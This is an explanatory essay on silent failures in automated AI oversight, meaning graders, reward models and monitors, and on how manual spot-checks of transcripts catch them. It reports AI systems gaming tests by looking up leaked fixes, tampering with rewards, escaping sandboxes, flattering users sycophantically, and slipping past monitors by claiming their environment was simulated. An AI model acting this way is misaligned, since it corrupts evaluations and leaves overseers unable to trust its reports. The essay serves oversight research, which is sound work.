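# Manual spot-checking and the silent failures of automated AI oversight

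## What automated oversight is and how it fails without warning

Automated oversight uses software instead of people to score, reward or monitor an AI system. Developers depend on it because current models produce far more output than anyone can read. In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched its records for signs that models had reached the open internet. The widest search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, each the record of one run. In manual spot-checking, a person reads a sample of such transcripts. People do this partly because the oversight software can break and still produce plausible numbers.

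### From a run to a decision

Many of the systems being tested are agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a command line or a customer database, over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes the parts of a test. A harness, the software that runs the evaluation, gives the agent a task and records what follows in a transcript. The transcript contains the instructions, the model's messages, its reasoning where available, and the tool calls and their results. A grader, which may be a few lines of code or another model, then scores the run. The harness averages the scores, and people use the average to decide, for example, whether to release a model or which of two models to buy.

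What an agent writes can differ from what it has done. It may tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, so a good grader for that task queries the database. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how people infer capability from the score, real-world usefulness from capability, and safe deployment from usefulness. An error in grading can therefore make all three inferences unreliable.

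### Graders, reward models and monitors

Evaluation graders are the most familiar kind of automated oversight. Some compare an answer with a reference or run a program against unit tests, small checks that the code works as intended. Others are LLM judges, language models that grade against written criteria. When a grader errs, people make a release decision based on a wrong score, which can be far off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from 42% to 95% on one benchmark after bug fixes and a switch to a less restrictive set-up.

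Reward models do similar work during training, where the scores change the model directly and no person stands in between. Strictly, a reward model is itself a model that developers have trained to score outputs. For mathematics and code they often use a program instead, under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such checkers, give the arithmetic of one widely used training method. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, the checker gives each response a reward *r* of 0 or 1, and response *i* receives an "advantage":

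A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the checker accepts one response out of four, that response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. If the accepted response was wrong and one of the rejected ones was right, this step pushes the model away from the right answer.

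Training a model on tasks where it can cheat can also make it misbehave in other settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have. In later simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox (the sealed test environment) and was willing to tamper with its own reward function.

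GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. A separate model reviews transcripts after the fact and flags suspicious ones for human reviewers to examine. The process doesn't direct anyone to check the unflagged transcripts, so a missed flag can hide an incident for months. In July 2026, an automated search at Anthropic missed transcripts that contained a real intrusion from that January. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another situation, in which a monitor never runs and leaves the same clean record as one with nothing to find.

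Published figures do not show how much monitors miss. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts that staff construct to contain misbehaviour), but not how many of the flagged transcripts get through later filters to a reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees had flagged independently, which is weak reassurance if employees notice only blatant cases.

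### Silent failure

A silent failure is a fault that raises no error and yields a number in the expected range. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, contrasts silent failures with loud ones, which set off alerts and which engineers then trace and fix. In a silent failure, the system returns the standard success code and passes every health check, but the content is wrong.

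In an invented example, a company tests a customer-service agent on four refund requests, and the task requires only the correct refund. The harness gives every run a starting score of 0 and calls the grader when the agent closes the ticket.

| Run | What the agent did | Did the grader run? | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refunded the right order, closed the ticket | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Refunded the wrong order, closed the ticket | Yes | 0 |
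| 3 | Refunded the right order, said goodbye, left the ticket open | No | 0 |
| 4 | Refunded the right order, closed the ticket | Yes | 1 |

The harness reports 50%, though the agent got three refunds out of four right. Runs 2 and 3 both scored zero, so the scores alone can't show that only run 2 failed, but anyone who opens run 3 can see the refund go through. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) describes the same fault on a public leaderboard and explains that such errors last because "a score carries no trace of how it was made."

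The same score can have many different causes. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on loosely specified business requests, 548 of 2,646 runs scored zero. Of these, 509 had produced invalid work and 39 had produced valid work that earned no quality points. For 61 of the 548, the surviving record contains no specific reason. *FDE-Bench* includes these counts, but *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), an audit of 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, found none that reported failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Conventions also differ between libraries. Verifiers turns a crash in the reward code into a reward of zero, while TRL treats a missing reward as "not a number".

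*GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses a stricter practice, marking a run invalid and repeating it when the evaluator fails. This might not have caught the failure in run 3, because the grader never started and so could not crash.

A program can detect a crash without any information about the task. It can detect a plausible but wrong output only if somebody has first established what the right output would have been, which depends on context. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) identifies this as a basic obstacle in its field. Sometimes an error signal does exist but never reaches a person in a form they can act on. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent system in daily use, counted at least 28 such occasions across 22 incidents.

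Bug trackers and incident reports probably under-represent silent failures. *FailureAtlas* argues that this happens because monitoring tools exist to catch loud ones. The argument is plausible, but it is based on how monitoring works rather than on failure counts. The paper's catalogue has only two silent entries, and failures that go unnoticed can't be counted.

### False passes and false failures

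A false pass occurs when the software accepts something it should have rejected, and a false failure occurs when it rejects something it should have accepted. These terms avoid confusion because the literature calls false passes both false positives and false negatives. Gupta and Joshi call a reward for a wrong answer a false positive. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors, counts misbehaviour that the monitor misses as a false *negative*, because "positive" there means that the monitor has flagged misbehaviour. The benchmark's "miss rate" is the monitor's false-pass rate, and its "false alarm rate", the share of benign transcripts that the monitor flags, is the false-failure rate.

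The two errors can cancel in an average. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, *b* the share of right answers that it rejects, and *p* the true success rate. If the errors depend only on whether the answer is right, Gupta and Joshi's formula for noisy rewards gives

reported rate = a + (1 − a − b) × p

If *a* and *b* are both 10%, a model that truly succeeds half the time gets a reported rate of exactly 50%, even though one score in ten is wrong. A model with a true rate of 90% gets a reported rate of 82%, and one with a true rate of 10% gets 18%, so a true gap of 80 points shrinks to 64. An average that looks about right is therefore poor evidence that the grader works.

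Automated checkers tend to make different kinds of errors. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, one study in the survey found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no incorrect ones, while an LLM judge made 33.6% false passes and 16.2% false failures. Unit tests usually err towards acceptance, since a broken program can pass every test written for it. Gupta and Joshi warn against treating these tendencies as rules. What a checker tests and who built it matter more than its type.

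Some errors also do more harm than others. In training, random errors in either direction mostly slow learning, but a false pass that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, a false pass tied to the word "python" cut the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With monitors, a false alarm reaches a reviewer who can correct it, but a miss does not. Reviewers can also create a false pass by dismissing a correct flag, as Anthropic found some of its staff had done with flawed training environments.

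Either error can come from the grading rule or from the code that applies it. In the refund example, the rule was sound, but the code failed to apply it to run 3. If the rule had been "pass any run that ends in a refund", working code would have passed run 2, where the customer got money back for the wrong order. Code faults can also inflate scores. *Position* (2026) describes an evaluation harness that recorded every script failure as a success because of a mismatch between two components.

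Most benchmark audits examine the tasks and the rules. Liu took the rules as given and checked whether the running software had applied them correctly and had correctly logged, priced and stored the results. A benchmark can do well on one kind of audit and badly on the other, so the distinction matters to anyone commissioning one.

### What counts as a spot-check

A spot-check is a person reading a sample of raw transcripts or outputs. Reading a model's summary of them does not count, because the summary is also automated and may repeat the error under investigation. Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcript of a real incident and found that they would have missed the incident because they accepted the model's written claim that its environment was simulated. The company's own staff had earlier relied too heavily on the same written reasoning, and Anthropic later said it should not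 have made such strong claims from it. A person reading the raw record can at least compare the reasoning with the tool results.

Measuring a monitor's agreement with people on a fixed labelled set is useful but limited. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, built such a set from manually reviewed transcripts because it had no reliable labels to test its monitors against. Agreement on such a set shows how a monitor handles those transcripts, but not whether it ran on last night's transcripts or how well it works on a newer model's. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose rate of correctly rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers grew stronger.

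Code review is the third thing people confuse with spot-checking. Liu traced each fault to an interaction between sensible components, often built by different people at different times, and judged that reviewing any one component would probably have missed it. Reviewers can learn from the code what should happen in a run, but they need the transcript to see what did. The transcript is reliable only if the agent's actions are kept separate from the grader's, and on the same leaderboard Liu found the two mixed together.

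### The five discovery routes

A discovery route is the way in which somebody first noticed a failure.

- Undirected reading: a person reads transcripts without a particular suspicion. Kirgis and colleagues began their catalogue of evaluation faults with a close reading of hundreds of agent logs, and Anthropic's guide for engineers advises teams to read a sample every week.
- Directed reading: a statistic looks wrong, and a person opens the transcripts behind it. The same guide treats a task that a frontier model fails on every one of many attempts as more likely broken than hard.
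- Machine scan, later confirmed by a person: a model or a search script goes through the transcripts and returns candidates, which somebody then checks.
- Recomputation or code audit: somebody recalculates the score from lower-level records, or examines the code. Liu found all four of the paper's errors by recomputation.
- Outside signal: a user complains, a security alert goes off, or another organisation discloses a problem of its own.

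Real investigations mix these methods. To find faulty tasks in a customer-service benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse. They then had LLM judges assess the transcripts, and finally checked each question by hand. This counts as directed reading because the investigation began with odd statistics, even though machines did much of the sifting.

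Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is harder to classify. An automated search found the transcripts, but Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The transcripts were already in Anthropic's records when that outside signal came, so crediting the search alone would overstate what automated scanning had detected unprompted.

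## Failures of tests and graders, and how each was noticed

Most of the ten failures below come from three families of test. SWE-bench and its offshoots, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, run tests on an agent's fix for a real bug in an open-source project. Tau-bench and tau2-bench test how well an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's written policy. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a group at Princeton, publishes results for many models on tests like these. In the table, "not stated" means the published accounts do not give the fact.

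| Case | What the score said | What was wrong | How far the number moved | Who noticed, and by which route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of tasks | Restrictive set-up, over-strict grading, unclear tasks | To 78% with a new set-up, then 95% with grading and task fixes | Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. Outside signal for HAL; Carlini's own route not stated |
| METR's threshold tasks | Agents that met the target had failed | The grader required them to beat it | Not stated | METR. Route not stated |
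| Tau-bench Airline | Agents passed 20.8% of tasks five times out of five | 25 of 50 tasks had faults | To 40.0% without them | Kirgis and colleagues. Directed reading |
| SWE-bench Verified, tests | Progress had slowed near 81% | Tests rejected working fixes | At least 59.4% of audited tasks affected | OpenAI. Directed: it audited tasks that models often failed |
| SWE-bench Verified, leaked fixes | Agents had fixed the bugs | Some had looked up the real fix | Not stated | Users. Outside signal for the maintainers; users' own route not stated |
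| SWE-Bench Pro at Poolside | A model had leapt 20% in a weekend, to about 64% | The same leak, then other look-ups | Corrected score not stated | Poolside's evaluation staff. Directed reading |
| HAL, ungraded runs | A general-purpose agent scored 0.30, well behind a specialised one | The grader never ran on about half its runs | To 0.43, a tie | Liu. Recomputation |
| HAL, costs | One run cost $149.98 | The harness counted model calls twice | To $74.99 | Liu. Recomputation |
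| HAL, action logs | The agent took every action listed | The list included the grader's actions | 68% of 2,334 records affected | Liu. Recomputation |
| Tau2-bench re-grades | New scores for old runs were comparable with the old ones | Changed criteria; in four files, a wrongly rebuilt test | −7 to +2.5 points on airline tasks; −59 to −82 in the four files | Liu. Recomputation |

### Correct work that the grader marked wrong

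Most of the rise on CORE-Bench came from a change of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, rather than from grading. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the HAL team reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, under the same grader. The effect depended on the model, since the older Claude Opus 4.1 did almost ten points better in HAL's scaffold than in Claude Code. The 42% was therefore a reasonable measurement of Opus 4.5 in HAL's scaffold, but misleading if taken as a measure of the model's ability.

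The other 17 points came from faults in the grading and the tasks. To allow for noise, the team had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result. The standard formula for three runs is

mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the three results. If the code prints the same number every time, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so a tiny rounding difference counts as a wrong answer. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered 96.12 where the grader expected 96.124991… Other tasks were so loosely worded that a sensible reading of the question led to a "wrong" answer. The HAL team checked Opus 4.5's responses on eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It dropped a ninth task because the dataset was no longer online.

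The HAL team manually validated each paper's results when it built the benchmark, but the best agents at that time scored around 20%, and few got far enough to expose the edge cases. Later agents often solved a task by a valid method that the team had not anticipated. The team concluded that automatic grading had been good enough for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark and that people had to grade the rest.

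The correction is also uneven. On HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, only the top row has a manually validated score. The other 48 rows show automatic scores, so the gap between first place (95.5%) and second (62%) is between a corrected score and an uncorrected one. It may matter too that the person who reported the faults worked for the company whose model had lost points, because developers have more reason to investigate their model's undeserved failures than its undeserved passes.

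A grading fault in METR's time-horizon benchmark penalised models for following instructions. The benchmark estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Several tasks told the agent to optimise until it reached a stated score, but the grader passed only runs that exceeded that score. If the target was 0.90, an agent that stopped at 0.90 would fail, while one that ignored the instruction and continued to 0.93 would pass. Anthropic, whose models lost points this way, credits METR with discovering the fault.

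Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug in HCAST, one of the task collections METR uses, that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. This may be the same fault, but their description is too brief to tell. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because the task's description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or its scoring function had errors.

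A reader could have caught the threshold fault in any affected transcript that included the instruction, the agent's result and the grade, but would first have needed to know which transcript to open. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organisation's current routine, in which staff check finished runs for reward hacking and for token budgets that were too small, and several people then review the flagged runs. Neither check would obviously flag a run that met its target but was graded a failure.

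Tau-bench Airline had faults in half its tasks. Kirgis and colleagues measured performance with pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task five times out of five. For *T* tasks, where task *i* has *n_i* runs and *c_i* successes, the general formula is

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ C(c_i, k) / C(n_i, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *c*. The measure is demanding. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run has only a 59% chance of five in a row. The 13 agents in the study averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the other 25.

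In nine of the faulty tasks, the reference answer broke the airline's written policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin. In another, a data-type error made the grader reject correct cancellations.

The figure of 25 depends on judgement. A team at Amazon separately checked the same tasks by hand and flagged 24, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50. As LLM judges, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. By the Princeton group's manual labels, the judges found nearly all the faulty tasks (92% and 96%), but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were wrong. With GPT-5 alone, the researchers would have thrown out 12 sound tasks.

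The search also covered only undeserved failures. It began with tasks that agents failed, and the judges had instructions to stop if a run had passed. The corrected score therefore removes undeserved failures but still counts any undeserved passes. An earlier audit that Liu cites found that tau-bench counts empty responses as successes, so the agents' real reliability on the remaining 25 tasks could be lower than 40%.

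### Tests that are too strict or too lenient

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified also started from failures. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examines the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that reject working solutions.

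That amounts to at least 16% of the whole benchmark (0.276 × 0.594). In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty. Three people had screened each task before it entered the set. If no solution could pass the faulty tasks, an honest agent could score at most 84%. The tests may accept some correct solutions and reject others, so the actual limit could be higher, but the faulty tasks still make a plateau near 81% less surprising.

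OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks that draws on Claude's assessments, found that overly lenient tests were the most common problem. For example, one task asked for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

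The random audit and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered different benchmarks, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, their methods of selecting tasks probably explain part of the difference. An auditor who starts from failures will mostly find tests that are too strict, because tasks with lenient tests end up among the passes.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR paid project maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review fixes from five models alongside the original human fixes. Kirgis and colleagues report that maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Not all of these were false passes, because in many cases the maintainers objected to readability or project conventions, which the tests do not measure. The result does show that a fix that passes the tests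 is often not good enough to use.

### Answers that agents looked up

Benchmarks built from old bug fixes have an inherent weakness because the answers already exist somewhere. SWE-bench was meant to give agents each project as it stood before the fix, but the copies also contained later history. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in 2025 that users of SWE-bench Verified had found agents searching this history for information from after the fix.

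Members of the SWE-bench team said they had read many agent runs without noticing the loophole. They said only recent models had begun to exploit it, and only in a small fraction of tasks. If so, their earlier reading was sound for the models of the time but could not catch exploitation by later ones. CORE-Bench's manual validation had the same problem.

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, later found the same leak in SWE-Bench Pro. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes how one of the company's models improved by 20% over a weekend of training, reaching a score that would have put it above much larger models at the top of the public leaderboard. No other benchmark showed a similar jump, so the staff suspected reward hacking. This is a useful exception to developers' tendency to investigate mainly their models' failures, because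 Poolside had strong commercial reasons to welcome the score.

The staff quickly found and removed the leak. When they reviewed more samples, they found agents looking for reference solutions in public copies of the projects and elsewhere online. If they had stopped at the first explanation, they would have trusted a score that could still include copied answers. People found some of these behaviours and model-based review agents found others. Poolside is also building LLM judges, which did well in early tests at flagging known kinds of cheating. Adams and colleagues point out that such judges catch only the kinds their builders already know about. The team also found the same weakness in three other benchmarks.

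Some transcripts are hard to judge even after careful reading. On a graphics task, one agent found a well-known program that resembled part of what it had to write. Adams and colleagues would not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a problem to similar solved ones is an ordinary engineering skill. They favour telling agents explicitly what counts as cheating, so that penalising them afterwards is fair. For measurement purposes, however, NIST considers a score unreliable if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood the rule.

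eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts it classed as cheating counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher estimate is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

Evaluators can also measure a known leak without reading transcripts, by closing it and running the test again. Cursor, which makes a code editor, removed the project history, blocked most network access and compared the new scores with the standard ones. According to NIST, the evaluation company Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks. This method measures how large the problem is, which reading a handful of transcripts can't do. But evaluators must first suspect the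 leak, and blocking the network can also remove legitimate help, such as documentation.

### The HAL and tau2-bench errors

Liu found the four remaining errors without running any agents. HAL publishes encrypted records of its runs and a script to decrypt them, and Liu used the records to recalculate scores and costs. For tau2-bench, Liu ran several versions of the grader on public transcripts.

#### Runs that the grader skipped

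HAL tested nine models on tau-bench's airline tasks using two scaffolds, Tool-Calling and the Generalist. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, while the Generalist is meant for many kinds of work. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling, which suggested that general-purpose agents do much worse than purpose-built ones on specialised work.

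As in the invented refund example, tau-bench's grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. That happens when the agent calls a terminating tool, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist finishes its work, sends the customer one closing message and exits. If the Generalist hasn't already made a transfer, the customer usually doesn't send the signal, so the grader doesn't run and the score stays at zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

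Liu replayed the agents' actions and applied the benchmark's original rule to every episode. The Generalist's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because the right outcome is an unchanged database. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. Grading every episode shifted all nine comparisons in the Generalist's favour, but the order of the two scaffolds changed for only one model.

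#### Costs counted twice

HAL's tracing software could log one model call as two nested entries, one for a wrapper function and one for the call inside it. Both entries carried the same usage figures, and HAL's code added them together. Whether this happened depended on the scaffold and the model's provider. Reported costs were exactly double the correct amount in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46.

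Because only some costs were doubled, the error distorted comparisons between agents in HAL's charts of accuracy against cost, which people use to choose an agent. The HAL team had removed redundant calls when it prepared transcripts for its own log analysis, but the code that calculated the cost column still counted them.

#### Grader actions in the agent's record

The tau-bench grader runs the reference solution in the same simulated environment that the agent used to work out what the database should look like. The environment adds every action, including the grader's, to a single list, and HAL saved that list as the agent's actions. In 58 records, the list showed the complete correct solution even though the agent had made no tool calls.

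Researchers who use these records to count an agent's actions or train a new model are therefore including some of the grader's actions. Deleting the last few entries doesn't reliably remove them, because they sometimes appear in the middle. When Liu replayed the saved lists for tasks with at least two reference actions, the result matched the recorded score 70% of the time. After Liu removed the grader's actions, it matched 92% of the time.

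#### Re-grades that changed the scores

Tau2-bench lets users run a new grader on old transcripts so old and new results stay comparable. Liu found that regrading could change the results in several ways.

- Banking: the maintainers announced a correct fix and warned that old and new scores were not comparable. The fix moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- Airline: a new release changed the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks. Its notes listed the changes but gave no warning about comparability. Re-grading changed the result of 77 out of 800 runs, some from fail to pass and some from pass to fail.
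- Telecom: the re-grading command used one agent's name to recognise a special test mode. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt their test without the customer's tools. Every replayed customer action then failed. The command printed a warning for each one, carried on and produced a score.

Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard within five weeks, but by early November they had not changed the archived records and had yet to correct the costs. The tau-bench and tau2-bench maintainers had not replied to Liu's reports by then, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault had not yet been approved.

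Recomputation can also go wrong. Liu's first audit counted an episode as graded only if the grader's actions came at the end of the record. The audit missed 73 Generalist episodes where those actions came in the middle, and Liu later published a correction.

### What a reader of transcripts could have seen

Although Liu found these errors by recomputation, a person reading transcripts could have noticed some of them.

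The telecom fault would have been the easiest to notice. In most of the affected runs, the re-grade found that the agent had solved the customer's problem but received a zero. Anyone who read a few of these runs would have had good reason to suspect the grader.

The ungraded HAL runs would have been harder to recognise. The published figures imply that nearly one in five of the Generalist's recorded failures should have been a pass, so even a small sample would probably have included one. But in most of those runs the agent was right to leave the database alone, and a reader would have needed to know the airline's policy and work out the correct outcome to see that the score of zero was wrong. The runs where the agent made a required change were clearer, but Liu found only 23 wrongly failed runs on tasks that called for a change. Liu suggests printing the

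share of runs that were graded next to the result. A label such as "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have alerted people who never opened a transcript.

Someone reading the contaminated action logs might have seen a complete, correct solution next to a score of zero and blamed the grader, when the agent had done nothing. They would have found the mistake by checking the model's raw output, where the listed actions don't appear.

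Reading transcripts would not have helped much with the other two failures. Both $149.98 and $74.99 are believable prices for a run of 50 airline tasks, so a reader would have had to add up the costs of the individual calls to find the error. In the airline re-grade, each score could be correct under its own version of the rules. The mistake was comparing scores from different versions, which no single transcript would show.

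Errors in the final statistical analysis are completely invisible in transcripts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one. METR models the chance that an agent completes a task of length *t* as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software should have chosen the values that best fitted the results. Instead, it also included a penalty on *β*², which made the curves too shallow. For the strongest models, this pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks, where METR had little data to hold the curve in place. When METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, recent models' 50% time horizons fell by up to 20%, although every transcript and every individual grade stayed the same. METR does not state who noticed the mistake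 or how.

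## Failures of reward models and monitors, and how each was noticed

Outsiders found several of the grader faults above because benchmark groups publish their tasks, scores and run records. Developers rarely publish what a reward model scored, so outsiders can see odd behaviour in a finished model but usually can't trace it to a reward.

Training also makes these faults harder to see, because the model learns to produce the outputs that the faulty reward favors. Its scores then rise, just as they would in successful training. Researchers can re-grade old benchmark runs after fixing a grader, but fixing a reward does not undo what the model has learned.

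A monitor's misses are harder to notice than a wrongly failed benchmark run, because they are mixed in with all the other transcripts it passed as clean, while the failed run at least leaves a zero that somebody might question.

The public record is thin. In all nine cases below, OpenAI, Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, disclosed a failure in its own systems. Three of the nine published accounts omit how the failure was first noticed, and none includes a monitor's miss rate in real use.

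| Case | What the score or monitor showed | What was wrong | How far the number moved | Who noticed, and by which route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, reversed reward (2019) | Not stated | A bug made training seek the worst-rated text | Not stated | OpenAI's researchers, after training ended. Route not stated |
| GPT-2, copied summaries (2019) | Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human ones | Labellers had rewarded copying | Not stated | The same researchers. They read summaries and counted copied sentences; order not stated |
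| GPT-4o (2025) | Offline tests and user trials looked good | The mix of rewards favoured agreeable answers | Not stated | Expert testers before release, by undirected reading; users afterwards |
| "Goblins" in GPT-5.1 and later models | No test or training metric pointed to a fault | One reward favoured metaphors about creatures | Use of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1's launch | Users and a safety researcher. Outside signal and undirected reading |
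| Claude models, exposed reasoning | Not stated | Reward code could see the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes | Effect unknown | Anthropic. Route not stated |
| OpenAI models, exposed reasoning | Not stated | Graders could see the reasoning | No measurable change in rewards | OpenAI. Machine scan |
| Deleted jobs at Anthropic | The first monitor flagged both incidents | A later filter kept them from reviewers | Two incidents | Route not stated |
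| AISI's monitor for cheating | Models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs | The monitor misses some attempts | Miss rate not published | AISI, by comparison with examples found by hand |
| AISI's cyber test, July 2026 | No purpose-built monitor was watching | Agents targeted real people and organisations | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI. Outside signal: a network alert |

### Two faults in the training of GPT-2

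In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the method. Labellers chose the best of four samples, a reward model learned from their choices, and training pushed GPT-2 towards text that the reward model scored highly. Training of this kind usually maximises something like

r − β × KL

where *r* is the reward model's score, *KL* measures how far the model's wording has drifted from that of the original model, and *β* sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the text fluent.

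Reversing the sign of the whole expression, r − β × KL, gives −r + β × KL. Training then rewards both low scores and drift, so the model produces gibberish. OpenAI's bug reversed the sign of the reward and, separately, the sign of the penalty. This in effect gave −r − β × KL, which favours fluent text with the lowest ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else.

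Anyone who opened a few samples would have seen the problem, but the researchers were asleep and noticed it only after training finished. They suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a bad run. The suggestion implies that labellers saw the outputs during the run. If so, they could correctly rate the text as terrible but had no way to report the problem.

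An OpenAI summarisation model learned to copy because of how labellers judged its summaries. OpenAI had told them to penalise inaccurate summaries but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are quick to approve. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had become what OpenAI calls a "smart copying engine". Only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries that people had written. The labellers still strongly preferred the model's summaries to the human ones.

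OpenAI's researchers disagreed with the labelers and thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better than the model's. Copying had made the model more truthful, though. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each of two collections and judged 29 and 26 of the model's to be accurate, compared with only 6 and 6 for the original GPT-2. The labelers had read all the training examples, but quickly and with a rule of thumb, and their judgments introduced the fault into the reward. The researchers, who read with a different question in mind, were able to see it.

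### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic.

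Before release, the company ran four kinds of check:

- Offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harms by malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update.
- Internal experts spent time talking to the model, a practice that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

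The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just become a reward. A model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well on both the test and the reward, whether or not its answers were good for people.

OpenAI released an update that had good metrics despite some testers' unfavorable impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

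The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. That describes the decision fairly, but the testers' warning was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to tell how much weight a vague objection deserved.

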